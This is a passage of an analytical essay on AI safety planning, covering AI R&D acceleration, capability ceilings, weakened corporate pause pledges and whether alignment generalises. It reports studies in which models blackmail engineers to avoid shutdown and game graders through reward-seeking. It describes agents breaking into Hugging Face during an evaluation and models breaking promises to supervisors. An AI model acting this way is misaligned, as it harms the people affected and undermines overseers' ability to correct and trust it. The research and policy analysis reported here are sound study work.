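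The best evidence on the other side comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR found no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In July, METR's economists had reviewed the possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

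A shortage of computing power could make progress much slower, but there is no reason it should stop progress at human level in particular. However, the more AI research depends on chips, the easier it is to impose a limit, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than ideas.

### What the companies' measurements show

Some of the most direct figures on automated research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a later post that shares its title with the September one. They are estimates of how often agents finish real research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

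| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. AI's abilities are therefore uneven even within AI research, so "human-level AI researcher" has the same problem as "human-level AI".

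The figures show that agents are quickly getting better at tasks that take a morning or a day, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going. Changes in which tasks researchers hand over can also skew the figures. If researchers now give agents harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the figures suggest, but if researchers have learned which tasks to avoid giving them, the agents have improved less. How much research speeds up also depends on the work left for people. A researcher who spends half the day on work that agents can do instantly, and half on work they can't do at all, can at most double their output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

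Another measurement is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

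These numbers are logarithms. They are easier to understand in terms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between. The perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 2% a year before February and at a rate of about 14% a year afterwards.

AI helping with the research could explain this, but so could a one-time catch-up by human researchers. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If human researchers were catching up, the line should flatten again once they have used up the backlog, but if AI caused the bend, there is no reason for the line to flatten soon.

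The bend in the loss trend might not be real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Some older models also divided text into different units, which may distort the comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. But he points out that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. So a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

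METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the overall speed of progress. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

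The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a good alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering and agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, so it might have got the same benefit later. Each company sped up once, so the industry is not moving four times as fast as before. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

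Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public data well, but METR saw internal data that it couldn't publish. Outsiders can't tell whether that data would refute his explanation. METR says much of the internal data had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Even if AI has already doubled the speed of research, we can't infer *r* from that. The speed could stay at double the old rate, or it could double again within a year. To find out which, researchers would need to know how much effort went into each generation of models and how much faster the next one arrived. METR has published a list of data it would like companies to release, but so far companies have released only some of what METR would need.

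### A measure of capability for a ceiling

A capability ceiling needs a measure, and Pachocki has suggested pretraining loss. Under his proposal, companies would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. He says loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be, but lists drawbacks to using it as a limit.

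A limit on loss would take no account of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. If companies had to keep loss above some limit, they would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also look for better ways to train models while they waited. Comparing companies would be difficult too, because they use different data and split text into tokens differently.

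An index that averages many tests would capture gains from reinforcement learning, but it would hide jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI's abilities across fields. Suppose a score of 100 matches the best human experts, and governments ban any AI that averages more than 100. One AI scores 100 in each of ten fields. Another scores 200 in hacking and AI research but only 75 in the other eight. Both average 100, so both are allowed, although the second is far more dangerous.

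Setting a separate limit for each dangerous ability would be better, because weakness at law could not then offset strength at hacking. But the purpose of stopping at human level is to have AI do safety research. That work involves designing experiments, finding bugs and working out why a model behaves as it does, all of which also help make AI more capable. A strict limit on AI research could therefore rule out the safety work, while a loose one would let AI speed up its own development, which the limit was meant to prevent.

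Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. That would make a limit on AI capabilities harder to enforce.

### Stopping small gains from adding up

Even with a good measure, an AI could gradually pass the ceiling. If testers can't detect improvements smaller than 5%, fifteen improvements just under that size could roughly double an AI's ability without being noticed. Regulators would therefore have to compare each version with a fixed standard, not just with the previous version. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has a similar weakness, since it would apply only when a model was much stronger than the last.

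Developers can often make AI more capable without training a new model, by giving an existing one better tools, better instructions or more time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that such methods make AI about three times as efficient every year. If that continued for three years, an old model could improve as much as it would from a 27-fold increase in computing power. A ceiling on capability would therefore have to cover the whole system that people use, including its tools and the number of copies working together.

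Companies also tend to find other uses for the computing power that a limit frees up. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI's researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Nobody broke the rules, and the restrictions reduced work on the most dangerous model, but they had little effect on total chip use. *AI 2040*'s ceiling would therefore need to cover every model a company was developing.

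Still, a ceiling could slow progress enormously, because improvements in AI would no longer speed up research. If *r* is 1 and software doubles in quality every six months, then without a ceiling it would be about a thousand times better after five years. If AIs kept doing research for those five years but nobody was allowed to use the results to improve them, they would work at a steady speed and discover enough to make software only about eight times better.

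Anyone who ignored the ceiling could get that eightfold improvement, and it would arrive all at once if governments lifted the ceiling in one step. Governments could reduce the danger by having the AIs spend most of their time on safety and by raising the ceiling in small steps, with tests after each one. But they would have to start while people could still check what the AIs were working on.

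## Whether a plan can be made for a world that will have changed

A safety plan for superintelligence has to work on systems nobody has built yet, in companies and under governments that may be very different by then. Some people conclude that it is unreasonable to ask for a clear plan.

Ilya Sutskever has some sympathy with this view. He set up Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligence directly, without selling weaker products first. He said "Maybe" when Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 whether that was still the plan.

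### Sutskever's change of mind

The main argument for going straight to superintelligence is that it keeps a company out of what Sutskever calls the rat race. A company with products to sell has to make difficult trade-offs to keep up with its rivals, while one that only does research can wait until it is ready. He said he might change course anyway, because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because it is useful for the world to see powerful AI. An essay about what AI will do may be interesting, he said, but reading it doesn't compare with watching an AI do it.

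Patel added that he couldn't think of another field in which engineers made something safe mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even if he built it directly. He imagines it as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns each job by doing it. Such learning would make planning even harder, because a year later the system would differ from the one testers approved on the first day.

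Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI early and in stages, because future AI is so hard to imagine. He compared discussing it to talking about being old and frail when you are neither. He thinks most people who work on AI can't imagine future AI either.

He also predicted that people would change. AI doesn't feel powerful to its developers yet, he said, because it makes so many mistakes. Once it feels powerful, he expected companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors to work together on it, and governments and the public to want to act. A plan could therefore be wrong if it assumes either that nobody will ever cooperate or that everybody will.

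Events in 2026 partly support him. In February, Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for weakening its safety policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June on national security grounds, within days of its public release. Anthropic's description of the politics may well have been accurate in February, but it was out of date by June.

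### Collingridge's dilemma

Legislators have the same difficulty. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or become dangerous by itself, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He thinks a detailed law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers.

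Anthropic therefore supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators could write more precise rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time to write those rules. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block a release. But he worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

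Amodei connects this to a dilemma David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

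Sutskever's remedy deals with only half of the dilemma, because releasing powerful AI teaches people what it can do but also gives customers and investors a reason to keep it. Early release is a good way to learn only if somebody can still withdraw the product. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a government can withdraw a model that is a few days old, but withdrawing one that hospitals and banks have used for years would be much harder.

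With AI, there may also be very little time between when it is too early to plan and when it is too late. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

### Methods that arrive with the capabilities

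The case against demanding a plan is most convincing for technical methods. As Pachocki points out, safety methods have so far come from building AI. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, language models did little except chat. They now use computers and run their own code. In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still admits that it can't specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards the model will need.

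If this pattern continues, the methods that could make a superintelligence safe may depend on discoveries nobody has made. Demanding a complete technical plan today would then be like asking someone in 2019 for chain-of-thought monitoring, years before models reasoned at length in words.

That is a good reason not to expect a complete method yet, but it gives little assurance that one will arrive in time. The pattern of methods turning up comes from a period when a method's late arrival did limited damage. A list of those methods also leaves out the ones that haven't turned up, such as a theory of how trained behaviour generalises. Researchers have also done some useful work early, including the 2015 work on the shutdown button by Soares and colleagues.

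The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a lapse in monitoring rather than a missing discovery. OpenAI already had a way to monitor its agents, but used it mainly on the work it considered riskiest. It was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected". A rule to monitor every capable model that could use tools would have required no prediction about this one. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for reinforcement learning and evaluations, starting with models as capable as Sol.

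### Plans that don't need a forecast

AI companies can plan for a future they can't predict by deciding in advance how they will respond to certain findings about a model. In the same way, a town can decide to evacuate if its river rises above five metres without predicting when that will happen. Just as the town needs a gauge it trusts and somewhere for people to go, an AI company needs a reliable test and a safeguard that works, or else has to be willing to stop.

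Planners can also test a proposal by writing out in detail how it would succeed. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and thinks most AI policies fail it. The group wrote *AI 2040* partly to test its own recommendations this way. It thinks the exercise is useful even when the forecast is wrong. It accepts that predicting a policy's effects in a world close to superhuman AI is like predicting how to fight a third world war, but the US military still works through detailed scenarios for a war over Taiwan.

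Suppose a developer has promised, "we will pause if a model becomes too dangerous", and one of its models then passes four of six tests for dangerous biological knowledge. The team that runs the tests thinks this is enough to pause, but the product team doesn't. A laboratory trial would take nine months to settle the question, and a rival plans to release a similar model in three weeks. The promise doesn't specify who decides whether to pause or what happens to the model in the meantime.

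The method has already helped critics of *AI 2040*. Davidson could calculate how dangerous a collapse of the deal would be in 2033 or 2040 because the scenario includes the amount of computing power in those years. A vaguer proposal would have been harder to criticise. But writing a scenario is much better for finding faults in a plan than for showing that it will work, because a scenario follows only one path, and a writer can make a weak plan succeed by giving everyone in the story good judgement.

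MacAskill and Moorhouse give a different reason to plan now, which is that some preparations are possible only in advance. They think an agreement to share power after an intelligence explosion is more likely if people start on it beforehand, when nobody knows who will come out ahead. Slow institutions also need time to change. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Congress could change a rule like that in a quiet year, which would be better than discovering it during a crisis.

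Their other suggestions include building AI tools that help people make decisions and starting to design laws on the rights of digital minds. Most of this seems worth doing under almost any forecast. Their proposal to spread data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries is a harder case. Doing so would make it more difficult for one country to seize control, but anyone who wants to enforce a ban by tracking chips would probably prefer a concentrated supply chain.

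### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and tied each level to certain capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer, said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

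The third level worked much as intended. Anthropic developed filters to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI took similar steps in June 2025, when its models approached the biology threshold in its framework.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself. It replaced some hard commitments with public goals and will grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside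 review in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.
2. The US government was giving priority to competitiveness and growth, and was moving slowly on safety.
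3. One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements by itself. The think tank RAND says the strictest level of security for a model's weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had contributed, as Firstpost reports.

The first reason is the most serious for anyone who wants conditional plans. Anthropic sensibly applied the stricter safeguards to itself whenever it wasn't sure. But it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting governments and rivals to act.

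More precise thresholds haven't removed the problem. In the July 2026 version, one trigger for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation could plausibly explain much of it. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That estimate was right at the threshold, but its range extended well above and below it.

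Anthropic could have dealt with the third reason without giving up the pause. Under the old policy, if nobody could make a model secure enough, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones until somebody could. The company dropped that commitment before it had to act on it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders therefore think Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome.

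### OpenAI's first critical model

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee.

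In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical standard would be, but it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to update the framework.

OpenAI slowed down by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and holding back its largest planned run for longer. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the older Sol model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

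While the large training run was paused, smaller runs continued under stricter controls, so the halt was less complete than a reader of the framework might have expected. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and released it two days later. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, both while it had a model waiting to be released.

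Accounts also differ on who was doing the judging. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who denies this and says the leaders for each kind of risk all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A single manager may coordinate this work as well as a single team did. Still, it is odd that outsiders were unsure who assessed catastrophic risks about a week before the company first suspected that a model had reached its highest level.

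### Why the companies weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

The companies' main defence is about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had stopped.

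This could be true. A pause certainly removes the risk from the careful company's own next model, so the argument works only if the company's research and influence reduce the risk from other companies by more than that. Anthropic and its rivals would each find this easy to believe about themselves, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

A promise to pause if others do is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic has adopted some commitments of this kind. But if two companies each make this promise, both can keep it without ever pausing, so somebody has to propose a date and check that both have stopped.

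OpenAI's framework has a different clause about competitors. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These are real restrictions, but if every company had the same clause, the least careful one could gradually lead the others to weaken their safeguards until they were just above its own.

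The record is therefore more discouraging for voluntary conditional plans than for conditional plans in general. Both companies acted when they knew which safeguards they needed and could afford them, as they did for biology in 2025. Anthropic says its safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The companies weakened their promises where keeping them might have meant a long pause while rivals continued.

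### What can be fixed in advance

Deciding who has the power to stop a project requires no knowledge of future AI. It is also the decision the companies have been least willing to give up. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. A legislature could choose those third parties now, even though nobody knows what evidence they will see.

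Triggers are harder to set in advance because tests become too easy, and a precise number can give a false sense of certainty when nobody can measure it precisely. But a plan can specify how to treat a doubtful result. It might count a threshold as crossed when the upper end of an independent estimate reaches it. By that rule, METR's estimate would have crossed Anthropic's doubling threshold in October, because the range went up to three. This rule would sometimes stop safe projects, and its supporters should admit that in advance.

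The same approach works for the standard of evidence. Nobody today can list the experiments that would show that a superintelligence is safe, but a plan can put the burden of proof on the developer, name the people the developer has to convince, and set the highest risk those people may accept.

A plan also needs a fallback for when the evidence is inconclusive or no adequate safeguard exists. OpenAI now has a good small example. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nobody has to know in advance what the model will do, because uncertainty is enough reason to pause. The equivalent for a whole project would be to stop training more capable models and keep running the ones that have already passed.

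Planners can't settle the technical method in this way, or its cost, or the position of rivals and governments when the time comes. They can only commit to reviewing these on set dates.

The people who write a plan can still decide in advance who may change it. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before reaching the levels where a pause was most likely, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its first critical model approached release. A law could require an outside body to approve any weakening of a threshold, or forbid changes while a model is close to the threshold. Companies would find such a law uncomfortable because a precaution they meant to be temporary would become a permanent ban if no adequate safeguard ever appeared.

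## Whether safety shown in weaker systems carries over to stronger ones

Nearly all the evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe will come from weaker systems, and much of it from tests. Learning step by step works only if good behaviour generalises beyond the systems and situations people have tested. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

### From test to real use, and from one model to the next

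Even in the same model, good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 10,000 invented claims and it handles every one honestly. In real use, it might discover that it can meet its monthly target by losing the files of customers who rarely complain, which was impossible in the tests.

The second gap is between one model and the next. After a year, the insurer may have good reason to trust the first model with real customers. But the next model has had more training on different tasks, and it might be honest for a different reason or not be honest at all.

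The second gap can widen the first. If the new model detects that the invented customers have no phone records, it can distinguish a test from a real claim, which the old model couldn't do.

A model can also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Its trainers couldn't distinguish this from seeking the coin until somebody moved the coin.

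Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sequences of tasks in over 100 ways and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive what carries over. This helps predict what an agent will pursue when the features are a coin and a wall, but it is much harder to guess which features of an office job are salient to a language model.

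### Anthropic's experiments on blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behavior out of its own models. The main tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

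Researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons helped far more. In the most efficient data, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

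| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked only if it was good. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

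The models in the last two rows of the table look equally good there, but they differed in a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Training on dilemmas like the test can therefore do harm by hiding a problem without solving it.

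Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in safety training. Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chat, while the tests had it using tools on its own. In this unfamiliar setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its training texts, including science fiction about bad AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

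They therefore tried changing the model's training data. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit also survived a later round of reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but that round was meant to make the model harmless. A better test would be whether the benefit survives the large amount of reinforcement learning that companies use to make models good at coding. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, which suggests that at least some of the benefit survives.

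These are some of the best results anyone has on the first gap, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because the team tried many versions of its data and kept what worked. Its methods may therefore be partly tailored to these tests. The team also has no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to stronger models, and it doesn't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

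Others at Anthropic sound less hopeful. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the blackmail experiments, in which several methods failed to carry over before a few did. It also fits another result from those experiments, in which even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, as if some of the training had affected a character called Claude and not the model as a whole.

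Results from one model don't always hold for another. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility brought broad improvements. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If they are right about the data, developers will need better examples of good behaviour as models get stronger.

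### Models that try to please the grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning might learn to pursue the task itself, or it might learn to work out what its grader, usually an automated one, rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second behavior reward-seeking.

Acting to please a grader is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), one of the study's researchers, gives examples of each without the other. A boat-steering program spun in circles because this scored well, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might see that it could fake its test results and decide not to because a grader would probably notice, in which case it behaves well only as long as it expects somebody to check.

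A reward-seeker and an honest model look the same whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader likes a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

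gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader likes it) − (rate when the leaders like it)

A model that ignores both has a gap of about zero, and one that follows its developers has a negative gap. Telling a model what the grader wants would have been easier, but models often recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did so and wrote its code the way users preferred.

The team applied the method to saved copies from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, a run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. On matters of coding style, later copies sided more with the grader, while their preferences among other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. The table gives how often it broke the promise:

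| What the model had learned | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The second row shows how badly a tester could misread progress. If both copies believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the tester would see broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and conclude that training was making the model more trustworthy, even though its honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed about the grader.

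Reward-seeking is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from weaker systems. A reward-seeker does well in alignment tests because someone is grading it. Training it not to misbehave may teach it only that the grader dislikes this kind of misbehaviour. Nobody knows what it will do when no grader is present.

The method seems to measure something real, since it gave an average gap of 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. But the o3 copies were unfinished models, so the result doesn't show that the released o3 would break its promises in this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. We can't tell from one failed replication whether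 Olmo had the wrong kind of reinforcement learning or too little of it, or whether the effect is peculiar to OpenAI's training.

A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cites two Anthropic reports that contain hints of something similar. In one, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes. In the other, Anthropic found that Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward. However, a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

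### Why varied training might produce reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to measure the pressures that training puts on each trait, which people have mostly argued about in words. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, presented a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

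For a much simpler calculation, suppose each success makes the strategy behind it 1% more common, and training consists of 1,000 successes. If all the tasks are of one kind, a habit that suits only those tasks is reinforced as much as the general strategy of pleasing the grader. So if the general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than the habit, it stays a thousand times rarer.

If the same training is instead divided among ten kinds of task, each with its own useful habit, each habit gets only 100 successes and becomes about 2.7 times as common (1.01¹⁰⁰). The general strategy works on all ten kinds, so it can get 1,000 successes and become about 21,000 times as common (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). Although it started out much rarer, it ends up nearly eight times as common as any one of the habits.

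This argument may still be consistent with the blackmail experiments, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training worked somewhat better when they added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions, even though the model had no use for the tools. The argument favours *any* strategy that works everywhere, and sincerely trying to do what people want may be one. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders make mistakes, because only a reward-seeker benefits from them. If this is right, developers should worry less about variety and more about how often their graders reward the wrong thing, which gets harder to check as tasks become too difficult for people to judge.

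### What the Hugging Face attack shows about generalisation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions for the evaluation, so their conduct isn't a fair sample of how the same models treat ordinary customers. The incident is informative because their good behaviour carried over only in part. In a situation nobody had planned, they refrained from manipulating people but still broke into other people's computers.

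Someone who had tested the agents beforehand only for whether they would manipulate people might have judged them safe. A model can learn one boundary firmly and another hardly at all, even though people often talk about alignment as a single quantity. We would expect this unevenness from training that covered some situations much better than others.

Reward-seeking may also have contributed. METR, which investigated the attack, found in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. An honest agent would have asked, or worked without knowing. Wanting to know is consistent with reward-seeking, but an agent that simply wanted to do the job properly might also want to know what counted as success.

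### Tests that models can recognise

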